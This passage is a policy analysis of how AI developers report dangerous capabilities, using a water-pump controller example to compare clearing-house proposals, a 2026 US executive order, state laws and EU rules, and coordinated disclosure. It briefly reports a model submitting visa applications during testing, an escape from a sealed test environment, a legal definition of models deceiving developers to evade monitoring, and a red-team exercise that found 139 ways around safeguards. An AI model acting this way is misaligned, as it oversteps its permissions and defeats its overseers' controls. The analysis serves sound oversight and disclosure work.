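| 12 | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees water systems | The make of controller and advice to disconnect it | Finds out which waterworks use it |
| 14 | The waterworks | The same advice | Take their controllers off the network |
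| 15 | Other AI developers | A statement that a model can help novices attack industrial controllers | Test their own models |

The manufacturer hears on day 11, which is a great improvement on the original story, in which nobody told it. The developer could do better by phoning the manufacturer on the first day. O'Brien and colleagues would allow this, since they meant the clearing house to guarantee a minimum of sharing, not to replace direct contact.

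Whether a warning reached the waterworks would still depend on somebody at CISA thinking of them. The proposed cyber group includes offices from the energy and treasury departments but not the EPA, which is responsible for the water sector. In the researchers' example of a cyber finding, the agencies responsible for each sector join only in the longer-term response.

In that example, agencies and the developer use the dangerous model to find flaws across essential services, and operators repair them. When an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little. But the gap may be shorter than a year, because open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by about six months in hacking ability.

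### What each recipient should get

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, pay more attention to what each recipient should learn. Only governments would receive details of how a developer trains its models and plans to use them. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, accounts of accidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards. A developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own. Specialist agencies might receive the reports on cybersecurity and biology, and independent experts would advise officials on subjects the government knew too little about.

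In the waterworks case, the government would learn the test result and how the developer had trained the model. A rival that took part and a professor who studied industrial control systems would each learn the result and the safeguards. The manufacturer and the waterworks belong to none of the three groups, so an agency would still have to warn them.

Kolt and colleagues would tell the government about training methods, while O'Brien and colleagues would keep them out of reports. An official trying to protect pumps this month doesn't need this information, but it would help an official predict when other companies' models might gain the same skill. The shorter report therefore seems better for an urgent warning, and the longer one for routine oversight by an agency that can keep secrets.

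The categories in Kolt and colleagues' scheme depend more on commercial sensitivity than on danger. Rivals and experts receive test results, possibly with the underlying code and data, which in this case might include the attack code. A government using the scheme would also need a rule for operational detail, such as the Frontier Model Forum's tiers for biology.

### The June 2026 order and its confidential framework

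The United States has since set up a narrower arrangement. President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026, weeks after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws. The order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says the order also rules out using its terms to create a mandatory licence. An earlier draft set the period of access at 90 days. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the change because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

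Classified tests determine which models qualify, and the director of the NSA controls the designation, according to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. The tests measure cyber skills, so a model that is dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to report what their own tests found. The order gives officials access to a model, but they may then have to find the danger themselves. In the waterworks case, they could spend 30 days testing whether the model can attack web browsers and never connect it to a pump controller.

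The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearing house for software flaws. The clearing house works with AI companies and with operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities to find flaws and distribute repairs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The controller flaw would fit there, but the broader finding that novices can now attack industrial equipment with a model's help would have no obvious place.

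Outsiders cannot tell whether the detailed rules fill these gaps. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House said on 3 August it had finished the testing framework, but did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. The framework was still confidential in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the companies nor the government had to publish results or say who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model. As of early December, the White House does not appear to have published the framework.

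The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. The center's Tim Harper argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) extends the objection to security. Hickok accepts that classifying the tests stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, but objects that many cybersecurity staff at companies that run essential services will not know what the tests show, and that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress.

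There are strong reasons to keep test items secret, but only weak reasons to keep reporting procedures secret. An attacker would gain very little from knowing how many days an agency has to pass on a finding, or which official must call the manufacturer. A waterworks manager could use the same information to find out whether anyone was supposed to warn her.

In October the administration became stricter about incidents. After Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form during testing, a new White House task force said that AI companies must report and remedy security incidents, but it named no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). NIST, the NSA and CISA also issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, including notifying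 the government (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). Both measures concern what a model has done. In the waterworks test the model did only what the testers asked, so there was no incident to report. Apart from reports required by statute, the developer could apparently still keep the finding from federal agencies.

### Reports that never leave the first agency

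Some findings may not reach any agency. Companies told O'Brien and colleagues that they feared leaks of trade secrets and damage to their reputations. Testers may also fear prosecution, for example if a model works out classified nuclear information and they then possess it. A company at odds with the government might also hesitate to volunteer bad news about its model. The June order lets officials help choose which partners get early access to a model, and a policy analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware warned that the government could use such powers against companies it was in conflict with. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

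A report can stop at the agency that receives it without anyone deciding to suppress it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to send some test results to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. O'Brien and colleagues judged that the bureau was not equipped to share the results with other agencies on the scale needed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the waterworks case, the government institute's staff could repeat the test, confirm the result and consider their work done, because their task is to test models.

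If the law defines dangerous capabilities vaguely, companies may report everything to avoid liability, and the clearing house may overlook an urgent case among the many reports. It may also miss small improvements that add up. Ten reports might each describe a slight gain in hacking skill and be labelled "Track", although together they would justify "Act". Several experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed wanted continuous monitoring for this reason.

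The researchers also noted that nobody had set deadlines for reporting, and they urged developers to tell outside researchers how soon to expect a response. A government clearing house could also commit to a deadline, for example by promising to tell the developer within a week which defenders it had alerted. If no answer came, the developer would know to call the manufacturer directly.

### When an agency would rather use the flaw

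Some agencies that receive findings also break into computers. An unknown flaw in a pump controller could help them spy on a hostile state or disrupt its equipment, but only until someone fixes the flaw. The US government decides whether to disclose such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current rules the White House published in November 2017.

A US agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a review board. The board's members come from about ten departments and agencies, including the treasury, commerce and homeland security departments as well as the NSA and the CIA. They consider how many people use the product, how much harm an attack could do and how likely others are to find the flaw, and weigh these against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations. The government then tells the maker about the flaw or keeps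 it secret, and it reconsiders secret flaws every year. The rules favour disclosure in most cases. But agreements with foreign governments or private companies can exempt a flaw from the normal review, so a developer should check the terms of any agreement it signs before reporting a flaw to the government.

These decisions depend heavily on the chance of rediscovery, which AI may be raising. At the higher monthly rate assumed earlier, a government that kept the flaw secret for a year would face an almost even chance that someone else would find it while its own waterworks remained exposed.

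The board also considers flaws in products, not the capabilities of AI models. There is no comparable public process for deciding whether to warn people about a capability that an agency would like to use. The NSA has interests on both sides, since it spies on foreign networks and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Under the June order, it decides which models qualify for review and may have access to them weeks before the companies that must defend themselves. It sometimes chooses disclosure, as when it announced the cryptographic discoveries in December. Still, a developer that has found a repairable flaw has good reason to tell the manufacturer before the government, or at the same time, because an agency has much less to gain from silence once the manufacturer is working on a repair.

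### Political reasons for silence

Officials may also withhold a finding because it would embarrass them. In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, at a security conference in Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation. The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, but NIST never published the completed report. People familiar with the matter told the magazine WIRED that officials held it back to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

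The evidence for a political motive comes from unnamed sources, who do not all give the same explanation. One participant suspected hostility to the report's references to diversity. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. NIST may have had good reason to withhold the 139 methods, since they might help people misuse the systems. But it could have published how the testers worked, which kinds of safeguard failed and how useful its guidance had proved. Some participants found parts of that guidance too vague to apply. Representatives of the companies attended the exercise and could learn from it, but other developers and the systems' customers could not.

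The government's AI testing centre has since become less open. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the centre, a small Commerce Department division known as CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two unnamed former officials said a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics feared officials would change or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the President might bring the centre more attention and money.

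A direct line to the White House would help if a finding needed an emergency response within hours. But informal reporting may leave no record of who heard about a danger and when, and Congress would then struggle to find out where a warning had stopped. Members of Congress began asking in August why the centre's public reports had ceased. O'Brien and colleagues had wanted the body that receives findings to be independent, as had Kolt and colleagues.

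### Biology has fewer channels

A biological finding would be harder to pass on than a cybersecurity one, even if everyone wanted to help. In cybersecurity, CISA already exchanges warnings with companies, and most flaws have a manufacturer who can fix them. The June order added the Treasury's clearing house to these arrangements. The September 2026 accord between the White House and six technology companies mentions biosecurity but relies on companies' internal controls and auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

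O'Brien and colleagues show the difference in a second invented example. Academic researchers find that a new tool can design viruses and disguise dangerous genetic sequences from the software that DNA companies use to check orders. The clearing house sends the report to the biology group. Officials then have to make and test physical samples in a secure military laboratory to find out whether the designs work. This takes longer than running attack code against a pump controller, and the test could be illegal in some cases.

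Afterwards, no single company can remove the danger. The developer restricts access to the tool, DNA companies work on better screening, and health agencies look for vaccines and treatments. The proposed biology group is therefore larger than the one for cyberattacks. It includes the Department of Health and Human Services and eleven other bodies, several of them inside the department, compared with a lead agency and three offices for cyberattacks. A larger group has more expertise, but it also has more chances to leak, and it may be unclear who should act first. The researchers expect others to build a similar tool within six to twelve months, less time than it usually takes to develop a vaccine.

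### Sharing across borders

The controller's manufacturer might be German and have customers on five continents, but O'Brien and colleagues designed their clearing house only for US companies, law and agencies. They left open how it should exchange findings with other governments and whether intelligence allies such as Britain and Australia should receive them.

National AI institutes are one possible route. The US and UK institutes agreed in 2024 to develop evaluations together, but O'Brien and colleagues noted that it was still unclear what information they could legally share. A joint test method contains no company's secrets, while a confidentiality agreement with the developer may cover a result from an unreleased model. Intelligence agencies have older channels, and the NSA briefed its British counterpart about the cryptographic weaknesses. But an agency usually needs permission to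 pass on an ally's secret, so the warning may again stop at the first recipient.

The United States could benefit from such exchanges as much as its partners. La Nación reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, so the British institute may well notice a danger that CAISI lacks the staff to look for.

Countries outside these arrangements lose most of their warning time. If the manufacturer spends a year helping American and British plants and then publishes the repair, a waterworks in Kenya learns of the flaw on the same day as attackers do. The waterworks may then need months to visit each pumping station. Kenya's government also has to accept other countries' judgement of how serious the danger is, because it hasn't seen the model or the test. If a Kenyan researcher finds the flaw first, she may not know of any office abroad that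 would take her report.

Sending every government the full finding would also be dangerous, because some would exploit the flaw and others could not keep it secret. Sending only the make of the controller and the advice to disconnect it is less risky, though a hostile agency would still learn where to look. The clearing house could give that advice to foreign water regulators on the same day it warned American ones, and share the flaw and the attack code only with the manufacturer.

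## What the law requires developers to report and what it keeps confidential

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union legally require AI developers to report some dangers, whereas pre-release testing by the US government is voluntary. Developers must report serious incidents and describe a model's risks when they release it. The three states also require regular summaries of the risks from a company's own use of its models. But a developer that finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model may not have to tell anyone for months, and may never have to tell the public if it doesn't release the model.

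### Which laws apply in December 2026

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws already in force. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois doesn't require published safety frameworks or independent audits until 2028.

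The state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to a model or recalling it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act states the duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice turns them into procedures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that regulators will assume a company following the Code complies with the act, while other companies must prove their compliance in a different way.

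The table compares the four regimes. "Internal use" means the developer's own use of a model, for example to write code or run experiments.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Yes |
| What triggers a report | A critical safety incident; the release of a model; a three-monthly deadline for summaries of internal-use risk | As in California | As in California | A serious incident; placing a model on the market |
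| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency, and the attorney general for incidents | The EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
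| What developers may redact from published documents | Material whose release would harm trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break the law | As in California | As in California | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Who else may see confidential reports | Legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies (incident reports only) | Other government bodies (incident reports and internal-use summaries) | As in California | National authorities on request; foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements |
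| What the public gets | Risk summaries at release; an anonymised annual report on incidents from 2027 | Risk summaries at release; an annual report from 2028 | Risk summaries at release; redacted audits from 2028; an annual report by January 2029 | A summary of the model report, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |

### What counts as an incident

The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the other two states use the same list:

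- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

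A dangerous test result is not on the list of incidents that developers must report. Even the Hugging Face break-in may not have qualified, because nobody appears to have been hurt. The most plausible ground for reporting it would be deception, but lawyers could argue about whether escaping a sealed test environment amounts to deceiving the developer.

The narrow list fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. California's legislature wrote that timely reports would help the government respond if advanced models developed capabilities that threatened the public. A developer can discover such a capability long before it causes an incident. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the purpose more narrowly, as ensuring that officials promptly track and address severe or high-risk events.

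The EU's deadlines also depend on harm. A company has two days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says these duties cover a model's whole lifecycle, so an accident during testing could count, but a successful test in a sealed laboratory would not.

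### One finding under four laws

Suppose the developer in the waterworks example finishes its test on 1 December 2026 and plans to release the model on 1 March 2027 in the United States and Europe. The company is large enough for all the state laws to apply. Nobody has attacked a waterworks, and the model has never left the company's control.

The developer does not have to file an incident report anywhere. The finding may not count as a catastrophic risk under the state laws, whose definitions are virtually identical (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon can qualify even if a person does the rest of the work. For cyberattacks, the definition covers only a model that acts without meaningful human oversight, and in the waterworks test amateurs directed the attack. A single incident would also have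 to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Cutting off a town's water for several days might not do that much harm.

The EU's rules are broader here. The Code requires signatories to consider the risk that a model will enable large-scale cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Enabling an attack can include helping a human carry it out.

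The state laws clearly apply if the result is more alarming. Suppose the model took over the controllers without human direction, and the testers concluded that it could do the same across a large city's water system and cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer would then face these deadlines:

- **1 December 2026, when the test ends:** it does not have to tell anyone about the result.
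- **During the next three months:** it may have to mention the result in an internal-use summary to California's emergency office. From January, the same duty applies in New York and Illinois.
- **Before 1 March 2027:** if it has signed the Code, it must give the AI Office a model report that describes the risks and its safeguards.
- **By 1 March 2027:** it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results under the state laws. Illinois asks for summaries of assessments made under a safety framework but does not require a framework until 2028, so its duty may be weaker in the first year.

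Whether the finding belongs in the internal-use summaries is debatable. The company might leave it out because the test measured what an attacker could do with the model after release. But a model that can attack pumps unaided could also do so while employees are using it, so a careful assessor would include the result. California lets the company choose a different reasonable schedule for its summaries, while in New York and Illinois officials must agree to the change.

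The AI Act also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the conditions for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. These conditions concern the model's general power, which officials usually judge by the amount of computing used to train it. The Commission might therefore know that the model exists without knowing about the pumps. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats evaluation as part of a model's whole lifecycle, but the model report is not due until the developer is ready to sell the model.

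The developer does not have to tell the controller's manufacturer or the waterworks on any of these dates. At the faster rediscovery rate assumed earlier, 5% a month, there is about a 14% chance that someone else will find the flaw during the three months before release. The public summary might not identify the controller either, because the developer can redact details that would endanger public safety.

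Postponing the release also postpones the public summary. A developer that never releases a model it considers too dangerous does not have to publish its assessment. If a competitor then released a model with the same skill, the waterworks would have had no warning from the first developer, which already knew that a model could have that skill.

Giving the model to an outside evaluator does not trigger the publication requirement, because the state laws do not count sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation as deployment. Giving a small group of companies access so that they can use the model probably triggers it.

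### When a company's own promise becomes enforceable

A company's own policy may require it to report sooner. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer promises in its framework to notify the federal government when a model crosses a cyber threshold, breaking that promise could also break the law. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government when a model needs stronger protection, and SB 53 could make that promise enforceable if Anthropic's framework contains it.

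This gives companies a reason to promise less. If a company writes in its framework that it "may" notify the authorities, as xAI had in its policy by August 2025, the attorney general has little to enforce. Companies can also weaken a promise later. SB 53 requires them to publish and explain a material change within 30 days, but not to get the state's approval.

The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The developer in the example could probably stay silent about its finding during the three months before release. But it would risk breaking the law if it told a journalist that its tests had found nothing worrying, because the exception for good-faith statements would probably not cover a claim that contradicted its own results.

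### What officials may pass on

The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to internal-use reports to staff with a "specific need to know". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses "authorized to know" instead, which emphasises permission more than need. Neither phrase helps much if the officials with access lack relevant expertise, for example in water systems.

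New York compensates for this by letting its office send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. When deciding whether to share them, officials may consider the severity of an incident, continuing risks and the need to coordinate with others. A summary that mentioned pump controllers could go to the state's water regulator, and perhaps to a city-owned waterworks. California and Illinois expressly allow officials to forward incident reports but do not mention internal-use summaries. An official in either state who wanted to warn the water regulator would have to decide whether the regulator's staff had a need to know.

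Officials could still issue a warning without sharing the report. California's emergency office offers local public bodies free membership of a network for sharing information about cyber threats, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The centre's web page also links to the portal for AI reports. SB 53 does not require the office to warn waterworks through this network, but it does not obviously prevent the office from advising them to disconnect a controller.

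The state laws also exempt the confidential reports from public-records requests. California's legislature justified this by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. But the exemption covers whole reports, including parts that wouldn't help an attacker. When a developer redacts a published document, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. The confidential reports need no such explanation, and SB 53 sets no date for making them public.

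From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and show it the unredacted versions of documents they have published. Developers may make the auditor read these on their premises or forbid note-taking. The auditor could find that a company had redacted a result only because it was embarrassing, but its task is to check compliance with the law, not whether anyone has warned the manufacturer. The state receives the audit report with redactions, so officials know less than the auditor.

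The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires European officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but they can still share information within government. Under *Article 75*, a national authority that cannot get the model information it needs to investigate a high-risk AI system can ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. This procedure is meant for checking whether a product complies with the law, and 30 days would be slow for a warning.

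Article 78 of the EU AI Act also lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which they have suitable confidentiality agreements. A waterworks in Kenya could therefore benefit from a report to the Commission only if Kenya's regulator had such an agreement, or if European officials issued a warning with no confidential information in it.

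### Does confidentiality make companies more candid?

A company that expects journalists, competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers to read its report has reason to write as little as it can. If only a few officials will read the report, the company's engineers can admit that a test went badly or that they do not understand a result. Companies told O'Brien and colleagues that they feared leaks, which supports this argument.

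Compulsory reporting does not remove the problem, because the state laws require summaries, and a company can comply with a vague one. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures about how they manage catastrophic risk. California's maximum fine for a violation is also small, at no more than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Officials therefore depend partly on a company's willingness to explain itself, which a promise of confidentiality may increase.

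But secrecy also keeps the report from people who could notice what is missing. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, published before SB 53 became law, argues that outside experts can find mistakes in companies' safety tests. It cites an independent analysis of OpenAI's published biological tests. The analyst could not tell from them whether the o1-preview model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. No outside expert could have made that criticism of a confidential summary, and a state emergency office may not employ anyone able to make it.

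The article also argues that biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately if a company learns that its model can explain new routes to a biological weapon. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded a policy institute, argues in the article that companies should tell the public sooner after they notice a capability. SB 53 has since addressed part of this complaint by barring large developers from releasing a model in California without publishing a summary of the risks they assessed. But the law still ties publication to release, which may come months after a company discovers the capability.

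A reader who commented on the article wanted more practical proposals and asked whether governments could require structured disclosure without leading developers to hide their models. A developer might, for example, run fewer tests if every bad result led to a public announcement, and confidential reporting reduces that incentive.

The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is strongest for the detailed report, which might include doubts, failed tests and commercial plans. It gives little reason to withhold the main finding from a water regulator or information about the flaw from the manufacturer. New York comes closest to treating the detailed report separately from these essential facts, because its office can keep a summary from the public and still send it to another agency. All three states serve legislators less well, giving them anonymised annual reports and letting officials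 decide whether to send anything more specific.

New York could go further without a new statute, because its office may consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It could propose requiring developers to report a dangerous capability within 72 hours of discovering it. The other regimes could adopt the same rule, though a deadline that short would work best for a brief notice followed by a fuller report.

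### How officials have used the reports

Developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents through California's portal, and developers can also use it to submit their internal-use summaries. The emergency office's web page does not give the number of reports received or describe what officials did with them. The first official account should come in the annual report that SB 53 requires from 1 January 2027.

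That report may contain little about dangerous capabilities. It must cover the incidents the office has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form, but SB 53 does not require it to cover the internal-use summaries, where a dangerous capability found without an incident is most likely to appear. New York and Illinois tell officials to include other information they consider relevant to the safety of advanced models, so they can describe such findings too.

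Anonymity may also be hard to preserve, because few companies build such models. If only one incident occurs in a year, a description detailed enough to help a waterworks could identify the developer, so officials may remove those details. The reports could still include figures that identify nobody, such as how many days officials took to warn those at risk, but none of the three laws requires this.

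## Telling those who can fix the problem first and publishing later

None of these laws requires the developer in the waterworks example to tell the manufacturer about the flaw in its controller. Security researchers have long handled such discoveries through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and later tells the public, on an agreed schedule. This works well for a single flaw with a responsive owner, but AI models now find thousands of flaws.

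### From private report to publication

In the early years of computer security, researchers sometimes published a flaw as soon as they found it. Software makers sometimes denied that a flaw existed or treated the person who reported it as an attacker. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation, traces coordinated disclosure to the late 1980s, when Carnegie Mellon University opened a centre for computer emergencies. The usual steps are:

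1. The finder sends the maker a private report that explains the flaw and says when the finder will publish it.
2. The maker reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The maker writes and tests a repair, or patch.
4. The maker releases the patch, often with a public notice and a number from the CVE system, a catalogue of known flaws.
5. Users install the patch.
6. The finder publishes the technical details, often some weeks after the patch.

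Publishing the details of a flaw lets other researchers check the patch and look for the same flaw in other products. The finder waits to publish them because attackers could use the details against anyone who has not installed the patch. But attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, so the patch itself reveals some of the details.

The date in the first step pressures the maker to act. Without a deadline, the maker could delay indefinitely, because a repair costs money, the announcement is embarrassing, and customers who do not know about a flaw cannot complain about it.

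Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix each flaw it reports. Until recently, if the maker fixed the flaw in time, the team published the details 30 days after the fix, and otherwise it published them at the deadline (Google Project Zero, 2019). When attackers are already using a flaw, the team allows only seven days. According to Security Magazine, the team said in 2020 that makers were fixing 97.7% of the flaws within 90 days. No one can know how many they would have fixed without the deadline.

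A deadline is only credible if the finder will sometimes publish a flaw that nobody has repaired. The maker's delay then puts its customers at risk. In 2015 Google published a Microsoft flaw before Microsoft had patched it, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment, as Tech Brew recounts.

Project Zero has also tried giving the public a little information at the start. Willis (2025) announced that the team would publish the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but no technical details. Google Project Zero (2026) lists, for example, a flaw in Apple's macOS frameworks that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January. An attacker learns little from this because macOS is enormous, but naming the make of a pump controller would give away more.

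### Shorter deadlines

In November 2026 both Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines. Project Zero now publishes at 90 days whether or not a fix is available, and will cut the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with those it reports on or after 1 January 2027. If whoever maintains the software does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

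Both organisations argued that AI had made the old deadlines unsafe. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic said it was seeing more rediscovery and no longer believed that a flaw could stay private for months. At the faster rate assumed earlier, 5% a month, cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance that someone else finds the flaw during the wait from about 14% to 5%. But the shorter wait helps only if the maker finishes the repair within 30 days, because otherwise publication reveals an unrepaired flaw to everyone.

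The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that Project Zero's new schedule would put more pressure on maintainers until they "burn out and give up". Many maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, are volunteers. Anthropic said it would send a suggested fix where it could.

Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether serious flaws should have shorter deadlines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports Project Zero's view that a flaw's severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find it. Even if that is true, a serious flaw does more damage if attackers find it, which is a reason to give the maker less time to fix it. But it also does more damage if the finder publishes it before it is fixed.

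Anthropic will negotiate the schedule for software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure. The pump controller would probably qualify.

### Which AI findings fit

Coordinated disclosure needs an owner the finder can contact and a fix that will reach users. Some of what evaluators learn about AI models meets these conditions.

| Finding | Who could repair it | Would a publication deadline help? |
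|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a pump controller | The manufacturer | Yes, though plants need longer than usual to install the patch |
| A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards | The model's developer | Yes, if the developer runs the model itself; much less if people have downloaded their own copies |
| Redesigned toxic proteins that DNA companies' software misses | The makers of the software | Yes, though some data may need to stay restricted afterwards |
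| A general ability to find software flaws | Nobody | No |
| Help with making a pathogen | Nobody | No, since the instructions may be just as dangerous a year later |

A developer whose model is good at finding software flaws has no single maker to notify, because the flaws are in everyone's software. It can limit who uses the model, but rivals will soon build similar ones. It can also let defenders use the model on their own systems first. Each flaw they find has a specific maker to notify and may be possible to patch, so it is well suited to coordinated disclosure.

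This approach is less useful in biology, because a vaccine laboratory with access to the model wouldn't produce fixes that people could install.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its partners

Anthropic tried giving defenders a head start in April 2026. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them, but did not release it to the public. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic claimed at the launch to have found thousands of serious flaws that it was working to disclose to maintainers, but that its research listed only one of the model's discoveries with a CVE number. Anthropic had published its main claim and withheld most of the operational detail.

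About 50 organisations received access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among them. Anthropic said in its May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its partners and staff had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. These companies were searching their own code, so they could start repairs without reporting the flaws to anyone outside.

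Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. It found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity and set up a convincing copy of a bank's site. After the maintainers patched it, Anthropic described the danger publicly and said the full technical analysis would follow in the coming weeks.

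In June the programme added about 150 organisations from over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also predicts that many other companies will have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Partners therefore had roughly that long to find and repair their flaws.

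### How many flaws people have fixed

The latest count on the public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains for open-source software is from 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
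| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The stages do not form a strict sequence, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside firm's review. Those reports may include false alarms. Some patches may not have reached users.

Human labor limits how fast flaws get fixed, since somebody has to check each finding, write the report and design the repair. In May several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic said at the time that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws already patched, so it is a poor guide to how long the rest will take. When some serious flaws passed their 90-day deadline, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days before publishing the flaws.

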